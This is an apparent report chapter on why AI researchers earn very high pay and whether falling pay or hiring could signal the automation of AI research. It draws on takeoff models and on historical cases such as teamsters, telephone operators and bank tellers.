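When a researcher leaves, the old lab loses their labour but usually keeps their knowledge, because colleagues there share it. That knowledge can spread again when the researcher next changes jobs. Wallstreetcn's report compares this to a famous dish whose recipe spreads once the chef leaves, so that no restaurant stays ahead for long. ByteDance reportedly keeps two similarly capable teams in some core areas so that it could carry on if a competitor took one of them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a single, closely connected ecosystem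 in which top researchers keep moving despite enormous pay. 宁明亮 cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. If a poached researcher soon leaves for another rival, the lab that poached them gets only part of the value that the contest model assigns to the hire.

### Superstars and leverage over compute

Researchers could also earn very high pay without a close race. The economist Sherwin Rosen identified a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. Epoch AI explains that this happens only when one person's work can reach a large market and several less able people can't replace that person. Actors meet both conditions much better than truck drivers. In American data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for the occupation, compared with 1.4 times for a truck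 driver.

AI researchers seem to meet both conditions too. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and a handful of models serve them all, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user. Labs also have too little compute to test every idea, so more staff can't easily replace good judgement. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all get the same two insights. If the third insight is worth $50 million, the lab could pay the superstar up to $50 million more for being one and a half times as good. A hundredfold gap in pay can therefore reflect a much smaller gap in ability.

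A large compute budget can have a similar effect. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and a researcher makes that compute 1 per cent more efficient, the lab gains about $100 million worth of computing power. The same improvement would be worth only $1 million to a lab spending $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2025. Siegler quotes him as saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should compete hard for the 50 or 70 best researchers. He also told The Information that their pay was small compared with the overall investment.

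Even when a researcher's pay is small next to the compute budget, whether it is justified depends on what the researcher adds. If a colleague would have found the same 1 per cent gain a month later, hiring the researcher saved about $8 million, not $100 million. But even a small contribution can justify a large offer at a very profitable company. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that $100 million could be reasonable for an AI superstar at a company such as Meta. That would be about 0.16 per cent of Meta's $62.4 billion profit for 2024.

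Competition still matters for superstar pay, because a lab that was the only possible employer could keep most of this value. But the bidders could sell unrelated products and still compete for the same people, so they don't have to be racing for a single prize.

### Smaller prizes and overpayment

The $1 trillion in the contest example, *V*, is the difference between what the winner and the loser get, which could be much less than the value of the whole market. AI's leaders believe the winner of the race to superintelligence will dominate the world, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery*. But several labs might end up with good products and large profits. If the winner got $600 billion and the loser $400 billion, *V* would be only $200 billion, and a poached researcher would be worth $100 million instead of $500 million. Investors told Axios in 2025 that leading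 AI companies would take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that forecast is about the market and is weak evidence of the reward for being first.

Open publication would also shrink the prize. Gan finds that the contest would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead, but that part of it would return if publication were delayed. Fast imitation has a similar effect, because know-how that rivals can copy within a month gives at most a month's head start. It would also weaken the argument from compute, since labs that had not paid for an efficiency gain would soon benefit from it too.

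Labs may bid too much because nobody knows in advance how much a researcher will contribute. The lab that overestimates this the most is likely to make the highest offer, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Another academic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that public contests for expensive recruits could also leave existing staff feeling undervalued and lead some to quit. If a lab had to give 1,000 existing researchers an extra $1 million each after hiring someone for $100 million, the hire would cost $1.1 billion. A lab that expected this would bid well below the value in the contest model, or try to keep its offers secret.

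Bids that make sense for each lab can be wasteful for the labs as a group. If two evenly matched labs each poach one researcher from the other for $500 million, they spend a combined $1 billion and their odds of winning stay the same. Loury likewise finds that firms in a patent race spend too much on research, because each ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances.

### Whether the premium depends on automation

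A race premium can arise without automation. It requires a large prize, close rivals and scarce researchers, and the prize could come from any product. Axios points to similar hiring sprees for internet networking specialists in the 1990s and wireless experts in the 2000s. Both happened long before AI could do research, so they show that intense bidding for technical staff can occur without automation, though they don't prove that employers were paying a race premium.

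Automation could still change the premium. Suppose AI makes every researcher at both labs ten times as productive. Each lab's effort rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but an extra researcher now adds ten instead of one, so the premium stays at $250 million. If AI systems instead work on their own and do the work of 9,000 researchers at each lab, an extra researcher adds only one to an effort of 10,000, and the premium falls to $25 million.

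Expecting automation could also raise the prize. Epoch AI suggests that labs may be racing to automate large parts of human labour, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to the winner. If this belief raised *V* from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, an extra researcher in the last example would again be worth $250 million, even with AI doing 90 per cent of the research. The same belief could raise pay at a lab where AI did no research.

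## What takeoff models and scenarios assume about human researchers

The wage calculations above take the level of automation as given. Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI will take over research and how much faster research will then go. Most of these models include people as one input among several, but none of the main ones discussed here includes a wage for researchers. The claims about pay below are therefore inferences from how the models combine people with compute, and the models' creators might not agree with them.

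### How research effort turns into progress

Most takeoff models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also take as their starting point. One version of it is

*g* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs only half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. *g* is its growth rate, *R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become once the easy ones are gone. Permanently doubling research effort eventually adds *λ*/*β* doublings of efficiency. This ratio, often called *r*, is the return to software research.

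If AI did all the research, better algorithms would let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. If their number rose in proportion to *A*, progress would speed up with *r* above 1 and slow down with *r* below 1. With *λ* equal to 1 and *r* equal to 1.25, each doubling of efficiency would take about 13 per cent less time than the one before. With *r* equal to 0.8, each would take about 19 per cent longer. As long as research also needs people, this feedback is weaker, because better algorithms don't increase the number of people.

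### Models that leave hiring out

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a takeoff model with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In software research, people and AI systems do the cognitive tasks and compute runs the experiments. The cognitive tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest.

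AI takes over more tasks as labs train models with more effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation. The length of the transition depends largely on the size of this gap and on the return to research, which he puts at about 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research spending. With his best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research and about five if it does.

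Davidson's model takes growth in the number of human researchers as an input. Hiring doesn't respond to automation, so the simulations can't produce a hiring freeze. The number of people working on AI software grows by about 20 per cent a year at first, and by 25 per cent a year once investors and companies "wake up" to AI's potential. At the faster rate, it almost triples over 4.3 years, the median time in the simulations for AI to go from 20 to 100 per cent of research tasks. Real hiring has been much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because that estimate includes sales and support staff and covers only a few companies.

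Pay could follow very different paths in this model. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks and only matches people's output on each one, research output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI labour is unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight.

When AI only matches people, a researcher is worth no more than an AI worker and would earn the same as before automation. When AI labour is unlimited, the tasks left to people are the only constraint, so researchers would receive the whole eightfold gain. With three-quarters of the tasks automated, pay could be anywhere from its old level to 64 times that level. Scarce compute for experiments would lower the top of this range. Staff would keep growing in either case. Once AI could do the last task, pay would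 drop to the cost of running an AI researcher.

Epoch AI's *GATE* does not model researchers. Its equations for hardware and software progress have the same form as Jones's, but with money in place of research effort. A research budget of $10 billion therefore has the same effect whether it pays 5,000 people $2 million each or goes entirely to AI systems. Anyone who thinks human researchers are a bottleneck can lower the exponent on spending, which makes extra money less productive, but the model still doesn't show how much of the money goes to researchers.

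The share of tasks that AI can do in *GATE* rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from the level where automation takes off to the level where it is complete. If those levels are four orders of magnitude apart, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that remained at the start. People whose tasks AI takes over either move to other work at once or never move. *GATE* can model wages across the whole economy, because people still do the tasks that AI can't, but it can't model researchers' pay, headcount or share of research spending. It also can't produce a race premium, because a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions and no labs compete.

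### When AI can replace every remote researcher

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, start where the other models end. They assume AI systems that can stand in for any research worker who could do the job remotely. They hold hardware constant to see whether better software alone could make progress accelerate.

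In their analysis, the answer depends mainly on whether *r* is above 1. They estimate *r* by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and conclude that software has probably improved faster. If *r* stays above 1, the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce much better ones within months. They think progress would be slowed by the time it takes to train each new generation of models and by a fixed stock of chips, which limits the number of experiments. But they think labs might find ways round both obstacles, since better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

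This estimate uses human researchers only as historical data. Soon after full automation, a lab could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. A person doing the same work could then earn no more than an equivalent AI cost to run. This cost would fall each time better software let the same chips run more AI researchers, unless the price of computing power rose just as fast. Labour's share of research spending would approach zero even if the lab dismissed nobody.

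Some forecasts of staff numbers count AI systems as well as people. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that each frontier lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Nearly all of these workers would be AI systems, so the forecast is compatible with a growing, constant or shrinking number of human employees.

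### Coding before research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from judgement, so it says more about which staff a lab would still need. Research effort in the model is *T* × *X*. *X* is experiment throughput, meaning how much experimental work the lab gets through. *T* is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that teach a lot. Throughput combines compute for experiments, *C*, with coding labour, *L*:

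*X* = (*αC*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *α* measures how much compute matters relative to coding. The median estimate of *ρ* is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87 and makes compute and coding weak complements. If the two had equal weight at first, unlimited coding labour could raise throughput almost ninetyfold before a lack of compute prevented further gains.

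The model takes roughly the square root of coding labour before entering it in the formula, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Doubling the number of coders therefore adds only about 41 per cent to effective coding labour, and less than that to throughput. Taste multiplies the whole result, and in the model a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much out of the same experiments as a median researcher. AI systems' taste improves as effective compute grows, and the rate of improvement is one of the main factors in how fast progress accelerates after AI takes over coding.

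In such a model, a lab would probably stop hiring ordinary coders long before it stopped competing for people with exceptional taste. Automated coding would let it run more experiments, which would make good judgement about which ones to run more valuable. Pay for coders and researchers with the best taste would diverge until AI had better taste than those researchers. The lab's labour share could rise or fall, depending on how many people were in each group.

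The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A lab could reach this point without laying anyone off. Suppose its engineers could produce 100 units of software alone, AI could produce 120 alone, and together they could produce 500. The lab would meet the definition because 120 is more than 100, but the engineers would still add 380 units to what AI could produce alone, so the lab would have good reason to keep them and pay them well.

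*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by members of the same group, describes staff more concretely. In its account of late 2026, junior software engineers face a turbulent job market while people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. By mid-2027, most people at the fictional leading lab can no longer contribute usefully, though the best researchers still add value through their taste and planning.

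Events by autumn 2026 partly resemble the first of these passages. Anthropic describes a change from chatbots that supplied short code snippets to agents that could write and edit whole files, and the junior share of its technical hires has fallen. But its technical hiring was still growing, and the passage is about the wider job market. The junior share at one fast-growing company could also fall for other reasons.

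The AI Futures Project has since changed its expectations twice. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Three months later, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such large revisions within a few months make it risky to judge hiring data against any one published date.

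### Labour's share of research spending

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a model that outsiders could test with figures on staff and spending. They combine three inputs into research effort: human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute, which here means the computing power that runs AI systems doing research. They don't assume a particular formula for how these combine. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

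(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

All three terms are elasticities. The return to research is the ratio *r* again, and they put it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

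For comparison, they take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude, which the authors consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold uplift would be only 9 per cent per point. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. However, this calculation averages over the whole period, and the authors think the gain per point is increasing.

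Their treatment of costs also gives the labour share of spending a clear meaning. If a lab chooses its inputs to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For example, if staff account for 20 per cent of spending, 1 per cent more researchers would add about 0.2 per cent to research effort. Even if the lab chooses badly, its spending still shows what it believes each input is worth. A falling labour share would therefore show that the lab expects a 1 per cent increase in staff to add less than before, which is a more direct sign of automation than a record salary.

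The same reasoning links spending to acceleration. In a simple version of the model, the middle term equals the inference share of research spending multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. If that number is about 0.3, inference would have to take at least half of research spending for the term to pass 0.15. If it is about 0.15, inference would have to take slightly more than the whole budget, which is impossible. These figures are very rough because they combine the paper's separate estimates, but they suggest that staff and experiments together should account for less than half of research spending before progress could sustain its own acceleration.

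Labs don't publish the inference share, so Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low. But it may be changing fast. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

As in the earlier examples, pay needn't fall even if the labour share falls a lot. Headcount needn't fall either. Acceleration in this model could begin with every researcher still employed, since the definition only requires that progress speed up without more researchers.

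### Whether people keep the last tasks

The models differ most over what happens once AI can do most research tasks but not all. Cunningham and colleagues list AI's lack of taste among the reasons human labour could become a bottleneck. Additional AI labour would then contribute less and less, and each person with the missing skill would become more valuable.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, based on the common observation that agents have so far gathered only the low-hanging fruit. Labs need little compute to check whether new code runs faster, but they may need an expensive training run to check whether a new model architecture is better. AI might therefore improve the parts of training that are easy to check and leave the rest to people. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI cuts one's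 use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would then slow to the rate at which the other process improves.

One argument for a short interval is that automating some research tasks speeds up the automation of the rest. This feedback shortened Davidson's best-guess transition from 12 years to five. He also points out that employers find it hard to reorganise a job around a system that can do only part of it, so AI might be close to doing the whole job by the time partial automation is widespread.

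There is also some direct evidence that AI's research taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on research decisions. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This makes it hard to treat taste as a permanent human advantage. But choosing well between options within a project is easier than deciding which projects a lab should pursue for the next year, and the same paper reports that AI systems still often fail at complex debugging.

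Forecasters also disagree widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These are different events, but it would be hard to hold both views without expecting full automation to have surprisingly little effect on the pace of progress.

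Progress might also become very fast while people still do a few tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for more than 99 per cent automation is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Neither result requires fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. If the remaining 1 per cent of tasks needed people, a small group of researchers could stay scarce and expensive throughout a takeoff.

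Oversight differs from taste because a lab might keep people in charge of decisions that AI could make just as well. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate at equal cost from research it has actually taken over, and note that slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in research that AI could already do. Headcount might then stay high even after AI could do all the research, and pay might reflect people's responsibility or legal role rather than their contribution to research.

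### How much warning the interval allows

The time between partial and full automation limits how much warning pay or hiring could give. In Davidson's simulations, AI takes 1.6 years to go from performing 20 per cent of research tasks to performing all of them at the 10th percentile, 4.3 years at the median and 14.6 years at the 90th. The table combines these intervals with the examples from the economic theory chapter, where pay peaks at about 75 per cent automation if tasks have an elasticity of 1 and at about 90 per cent if it is 0.5. It assumes automation proceeds at a steady pace and a lab stops hiring two years before full automation because it would no longer recover the cost of a recruit.

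| Time from 20% to 100% automation | Time left after pay peaks at 75% | Time left after pay peaks at 90% | Automation when hiring stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 6 months | 2 months | Below 20% |
| 4.3 years | 16 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 14.6 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years | 89% |

Falling pay would give little useful warning in the median case. Outsiders learn about offers and wage bills months late, and they would need more time to tell a real peak from an ordinary dip. If automation sped up towards the end, as feedback between AI and research would suggest, the warning would be even shorter. Only the longest interval leaves several years for a downward trend to become clear, though funding booms and downturns would also have more time to move pay for unrelated reasons.

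A hiring freeze would come two years before full automation in every row only because the table is based on the assumption that the lab knows when full automation will arrive. A lab that expected to need researchers for another decade would keep hiring until it learned otherwise. A freeze therefore shows what a lab's managers expect, and they could be wrong in either direction. The short interval is the most dangerous case for anyone relying on these signals, because a lab surprised by its own progress could still be recruiting at record pay a few months before AI could do all of its research.

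## What happened to pay and jobs in occupations about to be automated

Workers, like their employers, can anticipate automation, and this may change their pay before it happens. People who think an occupation will soon disappear may refuse to join it without extra pay, which economists call an obsolescence rent. If AI researchers think this way, their high pay could signal coming automation even at a lab where AI does little research so far.

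### Extra pay for a job that may disappear

Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, model an occupation under threat from a technology whose arrival date nobody knows. People work for two periods, first as young workers and then as old ones, and in the simplest version they choose an occupation for life. In each period there is a fixed chance that the technology arrives and permanently lowers demand for the occupation. A young person joins if

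(*w*ₜ − *ϑ*) + *δ*(E[*w*ₜ₊₁] − *ϑ*) > 0

Here *w*ₜ is today's wage, E[*w*ₜ₊₁] is the wage the person expects next period, *ϑ* is the lowest steady wage at which they would take the job, and *δ* is the weight they give the next period compared with this one.

Suppose the occupation pays 100 in each of two periods, and a young person is just willing to join at that wage. They then learn that the wage has a 50 per cent chance of dropping to 60 in the second period. If they care equally about both periods, they now need a wage *w* for which *w* + 0.5*w* + 0.5 × 60 = 200, which is about 113. If the chance were 90 per cent, they would need about 133.

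Employers hire fewer people at a higher wage, so employment falls before the technology arrives. The people who dislike the job most drop out first, so the wage settles between 100 and 113. When the technology arrives, demand drops and pay falls below its original level. Pay is lowest then because the occupation still contains people who joined when they hoped for higher pay. As they retire, pay recovers a little.

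The workforce also gets older. In a second version of the model, some people can change jobs when they become old. Older people have only one period left to work, so they would accept a wage of 100, and 113 attracts them. They are therefore more likely to join the occupation and less likely to leave, while young people stay away. If everyone could change jobs freely at any time, nobody would risk getting stuck, so there would be no obsolescence rent.

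In the task models, pay rises at first because AI makes each researcher's work more valuable. An obsolescence rent instead raises pay because fewer people are willing to do the job. Employment helps distinguish the two causes. If pay rises while employment falls, workers may be staying away, but if both rise, demand for workers must be growing.

### Horse-team drivers

Cavounidis and colleagues test the model on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons in the United States before motor trucks replaced them. They think that teamsters began to anticipate trucks in about 1910, when very few were on the road, and that trucks truly arrived in about 1919. By then, the First World War had shown that trucks worked, and the army was selling its surplus vehicles to civilians.

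| Year | Registered trucks | Male teamsters | Share of employed men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | About 10,000 | 421,983 | 1.38% |
| 1920 | Just over 1 million | 350,657 | 1.07% |
| 1930 | About 3.5 million (1929) | 177,815 | 0.47% |

The number of teamsters fell by 17 per cent in the 1910s and by 49 per cent in the 1920s. The first figure is less certain, because the official census count, which defines the occupation slightly differently, fell by less than 6 per cent between 1910 and 1920. Teamsters' share of employed men had also been falling since 1900, when trucks posed little threat.

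The study measures pay with union wage scales from Boston, Chicago, New York, St Louis and San Francisco. By 1919, teamsters' wages had risen 8.1 per cent from their 1913–16 level relative to wages in trades with similar pay, such as carpentry and house painting. They fell 19.8 per cent the following year and had not clearly recovered by 1931. Employment probably changed before pay, since the relative wage only started to rise in 1917, but the census counted teamsters only once a decade and the wage data begin in 1913.

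The rise in pay is the weakest part of the evidence. It lasted about three years, was only marginally statistically significant and coincided with a war that could have increased demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that American railways carried about the same tonnage from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. But railway freight is only a rough guide to the amount of work for wagons within cities. The main teamsters' union also had a membership equal to less than 30 per cent of the number of teamsters, so union pay scales may not reflect what most teamsters earned.

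The ages of the people joining and leaving give stronger support. Men aged 20 in 1910 were about 66 per cent as likely to become teamsters over the next decade as 20-year-olds had been in the decade before. Young men who were already teamsters were also less likely to stay. The oldest men became more likely to join and to stay, even though the work was physically hard. General labourers showed no such pattern. A drop in young recruits alone would have raised the average age of teamsters, but it wouldn't explain why more old men took up the job.

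An earlier version of the paper (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) found similar ageing among dressmakers and milliners, whose work was moving into factories. The number of dressmakers and milliners grew quickly before 1900, levelled off over the next decade and then collapsed. Without wage data, it is unclear whether these workers received an obsolescence rent.

### Occupations under threat from computers

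The 2024 version adds a test on modern jobs. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers would replace each of 702 occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues compared these estimates with changes in 301 large American occupations between 2005 and 2019. Employment in occupations judged certain to be replaced grew about 3.5 per cent a year more slowly than in those judged to be safe, while weekly earnings grew about 0.37 per cent a year faster. Over 14 years, these differences compound to roughly 39 per cent lower employment but only 5 per cent higher earnings.

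Some of these occupations may already have been losing work to computers. When the researchers kept only occupations that had grown until 2013 and had not shrunk much afterwards, the effects were smaller but in the same direction. The workforce in threatened occupations also aged faster. The researchers conclude that people were avoiding these jobs, since a fall in demand should have lowered pay.

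Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise offers another explanation. Pay also rises and employment falls when computers take over the easy parts of a job, whether or not anyone is worried about the job's future. The workforce might get older too, if the remaining tasks need experience. The two explanations are hard to separate using pay and employment alone. It would help to know whether young people were turning the jobs down or employers were rejecting young applicants.

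### When newcomers keep arriving

An obsolescence rent depends on people staying out of the occupation, which they don't always do. In the English cotton industry, handloom weavers' pay was already falling in the early nineteenth century, when power looms were still rare. Weaving plain cloth was easy to learn and many people had few better options, so the number of weavers kept growing into the 1820s. The number collapsed in the 1830s and 1840s as power looms took over. Pay therefore fell long before employment did, whereas in the obsolescence model employment falls first.

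Frontier research is much harder to enter than handloom weaving was, so a similar early fall in pay is less likely for the most experienced researchers. Pay could still fall early for parts of the job that many software engineers can learn quickly.

### When a machine takes most of the job at once

Telephone operators connected local calls by hand until mechanical switches let callers dial numbers themselves. AT&T, then the main American telephone company, began adopting these switches in 1919. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and that the last ones got it in 1978. Within a small or medium-sized city, however, the whole network usually switched over in minutes, after the company had spent two or three years preparing.

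The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after the switch. Feigenbaum and Gross followed existing operators through census records and compared them with similar women in the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that had not switched. Ten years later, the affected operators were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before, because employers hired more typists, secretaries and restaurant staff.

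Employment of telephone operators clearly fell when exchanges were automated, but what happened to pay is less clear. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages for young women in general settled much lower in these cities. That finding doesn't show whether operators had earned extra beforehand, but any such obsolescence rent would probably have been small, because as many as 40 per cent of operators left each year. At that rate, a typical operator stayed about two and a half years, so someone who joined three years before automation could expect to lose little from it.

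High turnover also lets an employer shrink easily without dismissing anyone. An exchange would lose 64 per cent of its operators in two years if it stopped replacing those who left. Researchers at frontier labs also change employers often, so a lab could cut its research staff quickly just by not hiring.

Cavounidis and colleagues note that the share of women operators in the telephone industry who were aged 16 to 25 fell from 80 per cent in 1910 to 30 per cent in 1940. Dial service mostly eliminated the simple local calls, and the long-distance and emergency calls that remained needed experienced staff. This change in the work, rather than young women's fear of automation, probably explains the shift in age. A lab may likewise hire fewer junior people because it has run out of junior work.

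### When the machine does one task and demand grows

Cash machines took over one of a bank teller's main tasks, but for many years the number of tellers did not fall. Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015) reports that the United States had 60,000 cash machines and 500,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. Branches became cheaper to run because each needed fewer tellers, so banks opened more of them. Deregulation also let banks open branches in more places. The economist James Bessen assembled these data from scattered sources, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). In *Tellers, toil and technology* (2015), Bessen argued that new technology was moving workers into new jobs more than replacing them.

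But teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010, and job postings by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps let many customers avoid branches. Bessen's data were accurate for their period but a poor guide to the effect of a technology that could replace more of a branch's services. Because postings fell much further than employment, they were the clearer signal of the decline.

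Tellers' pay changed in different ways. Machines handled routine cash, so tellers could spend more time selling and advising. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, mentions some evidence that banks hired more graduates at higher wages. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that new technology and restructuring raised earnings for college-educated workers, but the effects on tellers differed because the banks' managers chose different strategies. AI labs with equally good systems might also make different choices about staff and pay.

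Translators have also kept part of their job. Google launched its free translation service in 2006, and much commercial work has since shifted from translating a text to correcting a machine's draft. Agencies generally pay less per word for this, though a translator who gets through more words an hour may earn just as much. The combined number of translators and interpreters in America grew during the 2010s, but the statistics don't separate the two, so it is hard to tell whether translators' pay or employment moved first.

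AI researchers resemble bank tellers in the 1990s as long as AI does only some of their tasks and labs want much more research. If AI could do nearly all of the job, they would be more like telephone operators, whose work disappeared in each city within a few years of the decision to automate it. Strong demand for research would not protect them, because AI systems could meet it.

### What AI researchers expect

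Researchers will demand an obsolescence rent only if they expect automation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who used to. Seventeen expected AI to get better at programming first, then gradually work more independently until it could do research. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

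Most of those at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One lab researcher's plans assumed that the length of tasks AI could do would double every four months. At that rate, AI would be able to handle 40-hour tasks after about five more doublings, or roughly 20 months.

The loss of jobs or human relevance came up as a risk in only six interviews. One professor said that after recursive self-improvement "the companies don't need so many researchers" and that people would become irrelevant. A former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, once AI could do the whole job, a researcher's pay could fall by about 90 per cent before employing a person cost as little as using AI.

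These interviews are weak evidence of what researchers would demand in pay. Field and colleagues asked about risks and regulation, not about salaries or career plans, so the other 19 may well have thought about their own jobs without mentioning them. The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and some had been chosen because they had published on self-improving AI.

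### How far AI researchers resemble earlier workers

Unlike teamsters before the truck, AI researchers build the systems that could replace them. Their employers see the same progress, so a lab may stop hiring just as recruits start asking for more money. Cavounidis and colleagues expect the people who join a threatened occupation to be those who think the threat is remote. The opposite may be true at frontier labs, since participants in the interviews described "deep believers" in rapid progress moving there from academia. If the people who most expect automation are also the keenest to join, they are unlikely to ask for much extra pay to offset the risk.

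Equity could also reduce the rent. Suppose a researcher would lose $3 million in future pay if AI replaced them, but already owns $2 million of the lab's shares. If automating research raised the value of those shares by 150 per cent, the $3 million gain would offset the lost pay. Teamsters did not usually own part of a truck company, so they lacked this protection. New recruits have less of it, because they would forfeit unvested shares if the lab dismissed them.

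The size of an obsolescence rent also depends on what researchers could earn in other careers. Suppose someone could earn $500,000 a year for ten years in another career. If they join a lab, they expect AI to replace them after two years, after which they would earn $300,000 a year elsewhere. The lab would have to pay them $1.3 million in each of the first two years to match their total earnings in the other career. But if AI would also cut pay in the other career to $300,000 after two years, the lab would only have to match the $500,000 salary. In the teamster model, other occupations are safe from automation, which is much less plausible when AI can do research.

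On these figures, an obsolescence rent could explain much of an ordinary researcher's pay, which Epoch AI puts at roughly $1 million a year, but not the offers of tens of millions of dollars a year made to a few stars. Frontier labs also employ thousands of people, compared with hundreds of thousands of teamsters, and their offers vary enormously, so a rise of 8 per cent like the teamsters' would be almost impossible to detect.

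The clearest difference is in employment. Teamsters' numbers fell while their relative pay rose, but frontier labs have been raising pay and adding staff at the same time, so they must want more researchers than before. Recruits might still be demanding some extra pay for the risk of automation, but their reluctance can't be the main reason pay has risen, because it would have reduced hiring.

An ageing workforce would also be a weaker signal for AI researchers. The threat to teamsters built up over a decade or more, long enough for a man of 55 to retire before trucks replaced him. If AI could replace researchers within two or three years, people aged 30 and 50 could both lose most of their remaining careers. Reluctance to enter might appear earlier among students, who commit years in advance. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, more than three years before someone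 who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish. Falling applications to doctoral programmes in machine learning, while labs were still offering high pay, would therefore be better evidence of an obsolescence rent than the pay offers alone.

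## What outsiders can observe of lab hiring and pay

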